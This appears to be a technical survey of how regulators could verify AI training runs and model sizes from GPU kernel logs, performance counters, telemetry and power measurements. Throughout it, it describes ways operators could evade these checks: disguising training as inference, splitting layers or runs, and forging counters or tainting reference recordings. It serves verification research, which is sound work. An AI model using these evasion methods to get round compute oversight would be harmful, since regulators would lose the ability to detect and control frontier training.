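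1. Describe each kernel with six numbers: its running time, the data it reads, the data it writes, the ratio of reads to writes, the ratio of its input to its output, and how many kernels earlier the GPU produced the data it uses.
2. Feed these descriptions, in order, to a small neural network that estimates how likely each type of layer is at each point.
3. Search for the most probable sequence of layers, treating several kernels as one layer where appropriate.
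4. Connect two layers if one reads from an address to which the other wrote.
5. Estimate the dimensions of each layer from the amount of data it reads and writes.

The researchers measured error in the predicted layer sequence by counting the layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, then dividing by the true number of layers. They generated 8,500 random networks, trained the method on 80% of them, and got an average error of about 0.08 on the rest. For well-known image models, the error ranged from 0.017 for VGG19 to 0.132 for a large version of NASNet, or roughly 2 to 13 corrections per 100 layers. In a full demonstration on ResNet18, the method missed one normalisation layer and added a ReLU that wasn't there. It also left more than one set of dimensions possible.

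The well-known models were not among the random networks used for training, so compared with the 60-model test, this is better evidence that an inspector could learn something about an unfamiliar design. But Hu and colleagues' method needed the layer types to be specified in advance, and the seven specified did not include attention. The method would also have no sequence of kernels to analyze in a megakernel like Cohere's. Most importantly, it worked without kernel names, relying on order, running time and memory traffic. A later attack, Hermes, recovered models exactly by reading the unencrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU, which contains far more than kernel identities.

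### Models that are not on the list

Choosing from a fixed list with no option for "none of these" is called closed-set identification. Many classifiers do this by giving each known model a score, z, and converting the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum in the denominator covers only the models on the list, so their probabilities always add up to one. If an unknown model runs, the classifier still divides all the probability among the known ones. A random forest has the same limitation, because its trees can vote only for models in the training data.

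Other kinds of identification have the same problem. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a survey of ways to recognise radio devices by their signals, explains that a closed-set classifier will mistake an attacker's device for the authorised device it most resembles. Open-set methods first decide whether the device is known at all. A simple version rejects a device if the highest probability the classifier gives to any known device is below a chosen threshold. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (2018) argues for such methods in malware detection because new types of malware appear regularly. New AI models also appear regularly, and a rule on frontier training is mainly about models that didn't exist when the inspector made the list of known models.

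The threshold would be difficult to set because a strict one could make a permitted model look unknown after an ordinary software update, and a loose one could let a new model pass as the known model most similar to it. In the framework tests, even the best classifier misidentified more than a third of the models it knew after the framework changed. An unfamiliar profile could therefore belong to a new model or to an old one on different software.

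Anwar and colleagues deal with new designs by adding their profiles to the list, which works only if somebody has a copy of the model to profile. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a detector on models left out of its training data. However, their detector classifies the type of work, such as inference or fine-tuning, which is easier to determine for an unfamiliar model than its identity.

### Recent experiments on language models

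Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 identified language models, or estimated their size, from signals that don't include kernel names. The largest, *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), used NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. Customers can share the GPU in separate partitions, but the same driver handles these moves for all of them. The attacker runs a small program that keeps triggering moves and measures how long each one takes. When another customer loads a model or launches kernels, the driver is busy and the attacker's moves take longer.

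The researchers recorded these delays 100 times for each of 20 language models. Their best classifier identified the model about 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They then trained a classifier on recordings from one cloud provider and tested it on a machine from another, with different driver and CUDA versions. It was right 72% of the time. It relied on the burst of activity as each model loaded, so it was probably responding partly to the amount of data being loaded rather than to the calculations. It used no kernel record, yet it did about as well as the best of the classifiers that Anwar and colleagues moved between GPUs, though it had fewer models to choose from.

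In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used only power and temperature readings, taken about seven times a second for two minutes. They tested eight public language models, the largest with about three billion parameters, and identified the family correctly 89% of the time on average. Four of the eight models belonged to one family, T5, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. But within T5, their classifier told all four sizes apart without a mistake.

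Response times can also be used to estimate the size of a model that is not on a list. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes an attacker who can only send requests to a model and time the replies. For long prompts, the attack assumes that the time T roughly follows:

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

Here L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the width of the model. The attacker finds the constants α and β by timing known models, and can then use an estimate of the width to solve for the number of layers. This method gives a number instead of a name from a list, so it can apply to a new model. The result also depends on the hardware, since a faster chip can make a deep model look shallow. The researchers therefore developed a version for cases where the known models run on different hardware.

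Counters can also show differences within a single model. *MoEcho* (2025), a study of privacy in mixture-of-experts models, used a GPU performance counter to find how many tokens each expert had processed.

### From small models to frontier training

These experiments mostly tested easier conditions than an inspector would face in a large training run. Each profile in the 60-model test covered ten forward passes of a complete model on a single GPU, with one input at a time. Anwar and colleagues avoided batches because the attacker in their scenario wouldn't know the batch size. A frontier training run spreads one model over thousands of GPUs, uses large batches and includes backward passes. Splitting the model changes how many times each kernel runs on a given GPU, and the batch size changes how long each run takes. The most useful features in the test would therefore change even if the model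 stayed the same.

An inspector could ask the developer for the batch size and how the model is divided, then make a reference profile under the same conditions. This would work best when an operator has declared which existing model a group of chips is serving. The inspector could then run that model with the same software on the same type of chip, record kernel counts and times under several loads, and compare them with the operator's records. The experiments suggest this would catch an operator who had switched to a clearly different design. It wouldn't catch a switch to a fine-tuned copy, and for a new frontier model, the only reference profile would be one the developer supplied.

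A dishonest operator could also alter the record. Anwar and colleagues suggest adding dummy calculations and random delays to protect models from theft. An operator could use the same measures to confuse an inspector, though some would slow the chip down considerably. Some evidence suggests that crude interference wouldn't be enough. When Hu and colleagues added 30% random noise to their memory measurements, the error in the layer sequence rose only from about 0.08 to 0.16. But a deliberate imitation of another model's counts and timings would be much harder to deal with than random noise, and neither team tested one.

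## Estimating model size from launch arguments and counters

Anwar and colleagues could identify only models they had already profiled. A record that also holds launch arguments or hardware counters can reveal the dimensions of a model that has not been profiled. The total computation in a training run is harder to establish, because no single chip's record contains it.

### Which part of the record gave which answer

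Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, rebuilt whole neural networks from the traffic between a CPU and a GPU. In their scenario, a company sells a device with a private model on it, and a customer attaches a probe to the connection between the two. Everything sent to the GPU passes through that connection, and none of it was encrypted. The researchers first ran models they knew, to learn which kernel binaries belonged to which type of layer and where to find the useful values in each launch command. They could then record a different model while it processed a single image, and rebuild it within 5 to 17 minutes.

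| Part of the record | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Kernel binary | The type of layer, and some yes-or-no settings |
| Values in the launch command | Numerical settings, such as how far an image filter moves at each step |
| Memory addresses in the launch command | Which layers pass data to which |
| Data copied to the GPU | The weights |

The researchers had to know which kernel was starting to interpret its arguments, and a kernel that adds constants showed that a layer used them. But they calculated the model's size from its layers' dimensions. For a convolution layer, the number of weights is the filter's width × its height × inputs × outputs, so a 3 × 3 filter with 64 inputs and 128 outputs has 73,728 weights. Zhu and colleagues needed such calculations because the commands that copied large blocks of weights didn't include the blocks' length.

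The attack worked on three small image models. The researchers counted 8 layers and 544,522 parameters in the handwritten-digit model, and 72 layers but only 274,442 parameters in ResNet-20. The third model, VGG16, had about 15 million parameters. Each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original on a 10,000-image test.

Even this record contained little about how the models had been trained. It covered only inference, so it didn't show the learning rate or batch size. The rebuilt models also lacked dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training and do nothing during inference. An inspector with the same record would know the exact number of parameters but not how much computation was used to train the model.

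### Two counters and three unknowns

A company that would object to an inspector copying its model's weights might accept a check on how many weights the model has. Xu and colleagues designed Wave for this kind of check, using counters of each kernel's arithmetic and memory traffic. The code and data for their paper at ASPLOS 2026, a computer architecture conference, are in sept-usc's public repository, *Wave*.

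A simplified model with a width (h) of 1,024 and 24 layers has about 302 million weights, at 12h² weights per layer. Generating one token for each of four users takes about 2.4 billion operations, at two operations per weight for each token. A model four times as large would take the same number to generate one token for one user, so the operation count alone does not determine model size.

Memory traffic distinguishes the two. During decoding, the GPU loads every weight from its main memory at each step, however many users share that step. At two bytes per weight, that is about 604 megabytes per step for the smaller model and about 2.4 gigabytes for the larger one.

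One kernel's traffic can also give the width. Wave compares measured and theoretical bytes for the QKV step, the multiplication that prepares the inputs to attention. In the simplified model, this step uses 3h² weights, or 6h² bytes, so a reading of 6.3 million bytes implies a width of about 1,024. At that width, each layer takes about 101 million operations for four users, so the total of 2.4 billion implies 24 layers.

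The calculation depends on the model's attention design. In Llama 3.1 8B, several attention heads share keys and values to save memory, which reduces the QKV matrix from 3h² weights to 1.5h². An inspector who assumed 3h² would estimate a width of about 2,900 instead of 4,096.

### How closely counters follow a model's dimensions

Research on energy use provides good evidence on this. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that predicts how much arithmetic and memory traffic a language model will cause on a given chip. Across 151 runs, its predictions differed from the counter readings by an average of 3.3% on an A100 and 6.6% on an H100. The runs included training, reading prompts and writing answers, on models of 0.36 to 30 billion parameters.

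An inspector would have to work in the opposite direction, from the counters to the AI model. The inspector could predict the counters for many possible model sizes and discard the sizes that didn't fit. This would require a good model of the chip. When Karfakis and colleagues left the GPU's shared cache out of their calculation, their predictions of main-memory traffic on the A100 were wrong by 263% on average. The error fell to 5.3% when they tracked what stayed in the cache from one kernel to the next.

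Arithmetic counters can greatly overstate a model's size when a chip serves only a few users. Tiles have a fixed size, so if one has 64 rows and there is only one token to process, the other 63 rows are filled with zeros, and the counter includes the operations on them. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 generating text with Llama 3.1 8B carried out up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. Someone who ignored this padding could mistake an 8-billion-parameter model for one with 512 billion. The padding doesn't add weights, though, so the memory traffic would still match the smaller model.

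### Minimum and maximum sizes

Wave checks whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as its operator says. Checking the minimum protects customers from a cloud company that charges for a large model but secretly runs a smaller one. Checking the maximum is closer to what a regulator would want. For either check, Wave searches for a set of model dimensions that fits the counters but contradicts the claim, and the claim fails if it finds one.

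sept-usc's tests use claims that are 25% below or above the model's actual size:

| Claim | Claimed size | Is the claim true? | Should the program find a fit that breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least this size | 0.75 × actual | Yes | No |
| At least this size | 1.25 × actual | No | Yes |
| At most this size | 0.75 × actual | No | Yes |
| At most this size | 1.25 × actual | Yes | No |

A provider could try to pass a minimum-size check by adding useless calculations to a small model, but that would use up the computing power it was trying to save. Evading a maximum-size check can take less extra computation, because an operator can split a large multiplication into several smaller ones that look like the layers of a smaller model.

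The maximum tests include this trick. They use a width of 1,024, a feed-forward width of 4,096 and a batch of four tokens. There are 14 cases: one with no layers split, three with every linear layer split, and ten with between one and five linear layers split at random.

Splitting a layer changes its apparent shape much more than its total work. The first feed-forward multiplication in this test uses a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix and takes about 33.6 million operations. An operator could replace it with four multiplications by 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, each taking about 8.4 million. The total operations and the number of weights to load stay the same. Each piece needs its own copy of the input, which adds only about 0.3% to the memory traffic. A checker that adds up the pieces should still get the right size, but one that treats the largest multiplication as a whole layer could get it wrong.

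It is less clear how reliably Wave avoids this mistake. The repository defines what counts as an error in each test, but its description gives no error rates. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, credit Wave with 87–93% accuracy at distinguishing families of inference workloads, which is a different task from estimating model size. The size tests also cover only inference, with GPT-2, Llama and Qwen configurations on two gaming GPUs and an H100. They include no backward passes or models spread over many chips.

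If several GPUs split each layer, a counter on one GPU measures only that GPU's share of the work. If eight GPUs divide every weight matrix equally, a 400-billion-parameter model would look like a 50-billion-parameter model from any one of them. An inspector would need to know how the operator had divided the model before applying a limit to a single GPU's reading.

### The cost of measuring every kernel

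Wave collects its counters with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why a kernel is slow. Rahman and Tajdari report that this adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a minute of inference would take 13 to 54 minutes. The figure comes from them and not from Wave, whose repository describes an overhead test but doesn't give the result. A slowdown this large is plausible because Nsight Compute runs kernels one at a time and may repeat them. No data center could work that way continuously, and Rahman and Tajdari use the figure to argue for telemetry that slows the work less, such as power readings.

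Measuring only a few kernels costs much less. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, wanted to show chip designers how customers use their GPUs. They put the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at 2 to 10 times. Their system instead measures one kernel in every N, from a starting point that changes at random, and avoids counters that require running a kernel again. After u independent runs, the chance of having measured a particular kernel at least once is:

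P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^u

With one kernel in 100 and 1,000 runs, this is more than 99.99%. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the average slowdown was 0.045%.

The GPU driver already has each kernel's binary, so it can easily compute a hash of it. The system uses sequences of these hashes to group measurements from the same application without learning the application's name. The counters show what the hardware was doing.

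McDougall and colleagues combine samples from many users, while a regulator would want a total for one developer. Sampling could still estimate that total, because a training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times. If the overhead that Rahman and Tajdari report also applied to training, measuring one step in every thousand would lengthen the run by about 1.2% to 5.3%. The inspector could multiply the average measurement per step by the number of steps. But the developer must not be able to predict which steps the inspector will measure, or it could make those steps unusually light.

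Recording launch arguments instead may add less overhead, since it doesn't require running a kernel twice. Adding up 2MNK for every matrix multiplication gives the total number of floating-point operations without the padding. But this requires trustworthy software to record the arguments, and it would miss most of the computation in a megakernel like Cohere's, which reads the details of each multiplication from GPU memory.

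### From one step to a training run

Suppose an inspector has a reliable total for a whole training run. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training compute C for N parameters and D tokens is roughly:

C ≈ 6ND

The total fixes the product of N and D, and leaves either of them free. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, could be any of these:

| Parameters | Training tokens |
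|---|---|
| 25 billion | 66.7 trillion |
| 100 billion | 16.7 trillion |
| 400 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

This ambiguity doesn't affect whether the runs reach the Act's threshold, because all four do, but it would matter for a rule about the model itself, such as a limit on parameters. An inspector could resolve the ambiguity by measuring the model's dimensions in a single step, then dividing the total compute by 6N to find the number of tokens.

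For mixture-of-experts models, N in this formula means the parameters used for each token. Mixtral 8x7B uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token, so an estimate based only on the amount of arithmetic would be less than a third of its real size. The dimensions and number of the expert matrices would give the full parameter count.

The formula also omits the multiplications inside attention that compare tokens with each other, which grow with the length of the text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that these take as many operations as the feed-forward blocks once the text's length in tokens is about three times the model's width, or roughly 12,300 tokens for a width of 4,096. Repeating the forward pass to save memory raises the formula's factor from six to about eight. A run that needs 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula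 would then register as about 10^25 on the counters, so anyone writing a rule based on counters would have to decide whether repeated work counts.

Inference can produce totals just as large. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the average request has about 5,400 tokens in the prompt and 600 in the response. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, one such request takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations. A service that handled 100 million of them a day would reach 10^25 operations in 83 days. The inspector therefore has to separate training from inference before adding up the operations.

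The counts must also come from every chip used in the run. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for an H100, a 10^25 FLOP run would take 10,000 GPUs about 29 days. Each GPU would contribute 10^21 operations, which is far below any threshold in the laws and the draft treaty discussed here. If the records from 1,000 of the GPUs were missing, the total would be 10% too low.

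Even with complete records, it could be unclear which chips were training the same model, as with the pipelines compared earlier. Rahman and Tajdari describe a related form of evasion, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report. *Penrose* profiles each GPU independently and leaves the task of linking the records for future work.

A developer could also stop training halfway, save the weights and continue months later in another data center. The model dimensions would match across the two runs, but they would also match if the second run trained a new model with the same design. To add the two runs' totals, the inspector would need evidence that the later run started from the earlier run's weights, such as a hash of the saved file.

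## Detecting training from telemetry and power draw

An inspector must know which chips are training before adding up the operations in a training run. Several experiments from 2026 tried to identify these chips without reading any kernels. They used either telemetry, which is coarse readings of a GPU's state such as its power, temperature and memory use, or external measurements of its electric current. On ordinary workloads, the methods in the two main studies were correct about 98% and 97% of the time.

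### The physical signature of training

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same amount of text because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can't disguise all of the extra energy this uses. The developer can spread the extra work over a longer time or do less of it, but can't remove it without giving up the weight updates.

A training GPU is still not easy to spot at any one moment. A power meter doesn't show how much text the chip has processed, and inference can keep a GPU just as busy. Rahman and Tajdari tested arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory, as a possible shortcut. Of 286 non-training configurations on an H100, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Reading prompts came especially close to training, as expected, since it resembles training's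 forward pass.

Changes over time are more revealing, particularly during the optimizer update. By the earlier estimate, an Adam update moves 28 bytes per parameter but does only about a dozen operations on each parameter, or less than one operation per byte. The large matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes can do more than 2,000 operations per byte. The arithmetic circuits therefore spend most of the update waiting for memory, and the GPU's power draw changes.

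Power draw in training runs on many GPUs also follows a slower cycle. The GPUs all compute at once, then draw less power while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once per second and power drops by about 30%.

### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari took their readings from NVML, NVIDIA's standard library for monitoring its GPUs. Once a second, they recorded how busy the processors and memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the host. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the workload, whereas collecting the detailed counters that Wave uses does.

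They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 in disguise. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The detector worked as follows:

1. Divide each run's readings into overlapping windows of 30 seconds.
2. Calculate 166 features for each window, such as averages, variation and how closely a reading repeats after a few seconds.
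3. Train a random forest of 400 decision trees on some of the runs, then test it on the others.

The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of those without. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is still high for continuous monitoring. A GPU never used for training would produce 2,880 separate half-minute windows a day, of which about 90 would look like training. An inspector could wait for several suspicious windows in a row. This would work well if the false alarms were scattered, but would help much less if a few legitimate programs caused most of them.

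The detector also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and accuracy was above 99% whichever one they left out. Training on several GPU models mattered, because detectors trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own detector. They invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the detector after each round. To measure how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of disguise, they left one family out of the training data and tested the detector on it.

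| Class of disguise | Detected after training on ordinary work only | Detected after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
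| Exploiting knowledge of the detector | Not tested | 43–87% |

The detection rate for unseen disguises averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% with the two families that exploited knowledge of the detector included. Gargiulo and Kulp later gave this average as 98.2%, but that figure is the accuracy on the whole collection of runs.

Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught every new run that used that disguise. The result therefore depends heavily on which side adapted last. In the final round, the evader had a copy of the previous detector, which caught as little as 6% of the training until Rahman and Tajdari updated it. A regulator would have good reason to keep its detector secret and keep testing it.

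The most successful disguise mixed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a lot of inference, which reduced detection to 43%. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This result matters for rules on fine-tuning, but LoRA is a poor way to hide a frontier training run, which has to update all of a model's weights many thousands of times.

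The results on several GPUs are more relevant to frontier training. The detector caught at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-GPU runs, on machines with up to eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive way GPUs exchange data in training. None of their nine readings measures traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs, so the detector must have picked up this traffic through its effects on other readings.

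The study did not test large training runs, which use thousands of GPUs in many machines. It also covered only disguises that a developer can write in PyTorch, and none that depend on custom kernels.

### A probe outside the chip

Measurements from outside the GPU can show activity that its telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure the power of a whole desktop computer during 49 workloads. Some disguised workloads made the CPU work hard, which the GPU's readings didn't include. During these workloads, the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's own reading, compared with 68 to 80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work.

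Gargiulo and Kulp measured changes in current with a coil clamped around an H200's power cables, using none of the GPU's own readings. They made 930 genuine five-second recordings, sampling about ten million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads.

Their detector first classified the work as AI or not, then as training or inference. It used 30 features of the signal's frequencies and rhythm, none of which depended on the overall strength of the current. On models left out of its training data, it was right 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

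The inference recordings were a hard test in one respect, because they used the same batch sizes as training and consisted of forward passes over whole sequences. Only the backward pass and the weight update set training apart. But the recordings included no decoding, which is a large part of a chatbot server's work.

Such fast sampling was unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95% after Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, because almost all of the useful signal was at low frequencies. The phases differed most clearly below 200 cycles per second. The optimizer update, which was quieter than the forward and backward passes, stood out most.

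Another 680 recordings tested four disguises. A detector trained on the other three caught at least 99% of the training under each disguise except LoRA mixed with inference. For that one, detection was 48–88%, a range that reflects uncertainty across the 17 models. The update took up only about 1% of each recording, so it barely affected features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself:

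depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal) / (median signal)

The depth is close to zero during steady forward and backward passes. In the disguised LoRA recordings, it was typically about 0.68, meaning the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. To avoid mistaking an idle moment for an update, the rule also requires most of the signal during the dip to be at low frequencies. With this rule, detection rose from 48–88% to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so the original range is a better guide to how the detector would handle a new disguise.

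The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. The same amount of training would therefore take 1.4 to 3.3 times as much GPU time.

### Checking declared work

A detector that works well on one set of recordings may do badly on another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from an H200. One flagged all the prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it, but missed all of one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and the signal features differed slightly, which may explain part of the failure.

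Kimpson's own monitor works without examples of training. The operator declares what the GPU will do, and the inspector records the current while the GPU does that work. The monitor raises an alarm if later readings differ from that recording. In this test, the declared work was processing prompts, generating output and idling, all with a small model of 168 million parameters.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows with hidden training. On a test day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on a busy server.

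An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. Non-AI programs kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also depends on trustworthy reference recordings. Kimpson found that if the operator trained a model while the inspector was making the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they knew to be training.

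### From one GPU to a data center

Measuring a whole building's power draw would be easier than putting a probe on every GPU, but the total alone isn't enough to detect training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and notes that the size of the load doesn't show that the site is an AI facility.

Kimpson and colleagues instead look for the rhythm of training steps. Because delays and changes in temperature can speed up or slow down a run, their method has to follow a rhythm that drifts:

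1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power rises and falls at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without making large jumps.
4. Report training if the path's average score is above a threshold.

In simulations of a data center, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of the windows without it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and can't average over too long a period. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a regular oscillation of frequency f to this fraction of its size:

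|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If the oscillation repeats once per second, averaging over half a second leaves about 64% of it. Averaging over a full second removes it, because each reading covers one complete cycle. With one-second averaging, detection in the simulations fell to 32%.

Making the training steps extremely irregular was the only one of eight classes of disguise that hid a large share of the activity. The strongest version hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still detected 87% of the runs over a full day. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

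These figures would be very encouraging if they held in a real data center, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from one. They based the training part of their simulation on published data and built the inference part themselves. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so inference in large synchronised batches could trigger it. Equipment that smooths a data center's power demand to help the electricity grid could unintentionally hide the rhythm.

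The size of a run is much harder to infer from power draw. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers estimated how much hidden computation a power meter could rule out. The energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the values being processed, so the same energy can support very different amounts of work. They calculated that, in the worst case, hidden work on an A100 could equal 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity, and they demonstrated 0.41 times in practice. Power readings may therefore be good evidence that training is happening but a poor way to enforce a FLOP threshold.

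### Training of what kind, and for what purpose

Detectors based on power and telemetry don't rely on developers using particular kernels. For example, building the Adam update from ordinary kernels would hide it from a kernel log but move even more data through memory, so the dip in the signal would probably last longer. But none of these studies tested such a change, or training methods without a backward pass.

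Changes in how developers train models could also weaken the signature. GPUs that only generate answers for reinforcement learning would look like they were running inference. Ansari warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

The detectors give no information about what a model is being trained for, so the hospital and the drone unit in the earlier example would both register only as training. Rahman and Tajdari consider this an advantage, because the detectors' readings don't expose a customer's data, code or model weights.

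### When the owner controls the chip

Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures assume that nobody has falsified the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer who can't alter the host system, but a developer who owns the chips could report invented readings or replay old ones. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for a tamper-resistant path from the sensors, signed readings, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

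NVIDIA has sold a graphics card whose driver tried to recognise a workload by its behaviour. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards intended for gamers. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect mining and limit it. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the driver looked for specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut mining efficiency by about half.

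The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA accidentally released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company put revised limiters on later cards, but mining programs gradually recovered the lost speed. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash was offering software that ran most of the limited cards at full speed. NVIDIA had to recognise only one well-known algorithm, which is much easier than recognising training in general. It had difficulty enforcing the limit because miners controlled the cards and the software on them.

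Monfared and colleagues ask what an inspector could still learn if neither the host nor the GPU were trustworthy. They send the GPU a task and time its answer from outside. Three of their four tests use heavy calculations, which take longer if the chip is also doing something else. The fourth checks whether the GPU's memory is free for the inspector's use:

1. The inspector fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data.
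2. At an unpredictable time, the inspector sends a new random number.
3. The GPU has to combine that number with the stored data and return a hash.
4. The inspector checks the answer and how long it took.

If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In a test with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion parameters caused a visible delay because the GPU's memory couldn't hold both the model and the test data.

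The three tests based on calculation use extra power and slow down legitimate work if they run continuously. The memory test takes little computing time but occupies memory that a large model would need.

A slow answer shows that something is competing for the chip or its memory, but not that the competing program is training a model. Monfared and colleagues used language models running inference as the competing programs, so they didn't test whether training would look different. They also didn't set thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

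## What verification proposals record instead

Most of the main proposals for verifying compliance with AI agreements would give inspectors evidence about the model's weights or its inputs and outputs, and some way to repeat part of the computation. None relies on a list of kernels alone. Few of the proposed systems exist yet, so the proposals mainly reflect what specialists expect to be useful.

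### Kernels as one source among five

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that each AI chip be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. They call the combination a flexHEG. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and signs statements about its work, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. Any attempt to open the enclosure triggers erasure of the signing key.

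Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list five things the guarantee processor could measure:

| Source | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Memory | The state of the work, including the model's design and weights |
| Kernels sent to the chip | Features of the workload, if the chip can be trusted to execute them |
| Network traffic | How many chips work together, and on what |
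| Performance counters | Arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips |
| Power | The type of work, and unusual patterns |

The condition on kernels matters because a device beside the chip records only what the host sends to the chip. A tampered chip could receive an inference kernel and run something else. Counters have a similar weakness because the chip itself keeps them. Power draw is harder to fake without physical changes, but measurements of it contain less detail.

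Petrie and Aarne recommend combining sources because a cheat would then have to falsify all of them consistently. An operator who deleted some kernels from the log would also have to explain the extra power and network traffic. This works only if the sources are independent, because compromised firmware could falsify every reading that passes through it.

For the long term, Petrie and Aarne favour a more detailed record, in which the developer declares every operation and the blocks of memory it uses. The guarantee processor repeats a random part of each operation and compares the results. If the chip is trustworthy, the operations can be read from the kernels, without the developer declaring them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs ten kernels a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe, which comes to a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. Ten a second looks low, because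 at a plausible sustained speed an H100 would finish one of the large multiplications in the earlier layer comparison in about three milliseconds and could run over 300 a second. With this much data, each group of chips would probably have to summarise its own records.

Researchers have already built a kernel log that an outside verifier can check. *WarpGuard* (2026) describes a system for detecting attacks that change the path a program takes. For each launch, the system sends the verifier a counter, a hash of the kernel's code, and the grid and block dimensions. The hash covers the type and position of each instruction, so two versions of a kernel that differ only in a matrix size written into the code might have the same hash. The launch record contains nothing about the weights or the data.

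### Tying the record to a model

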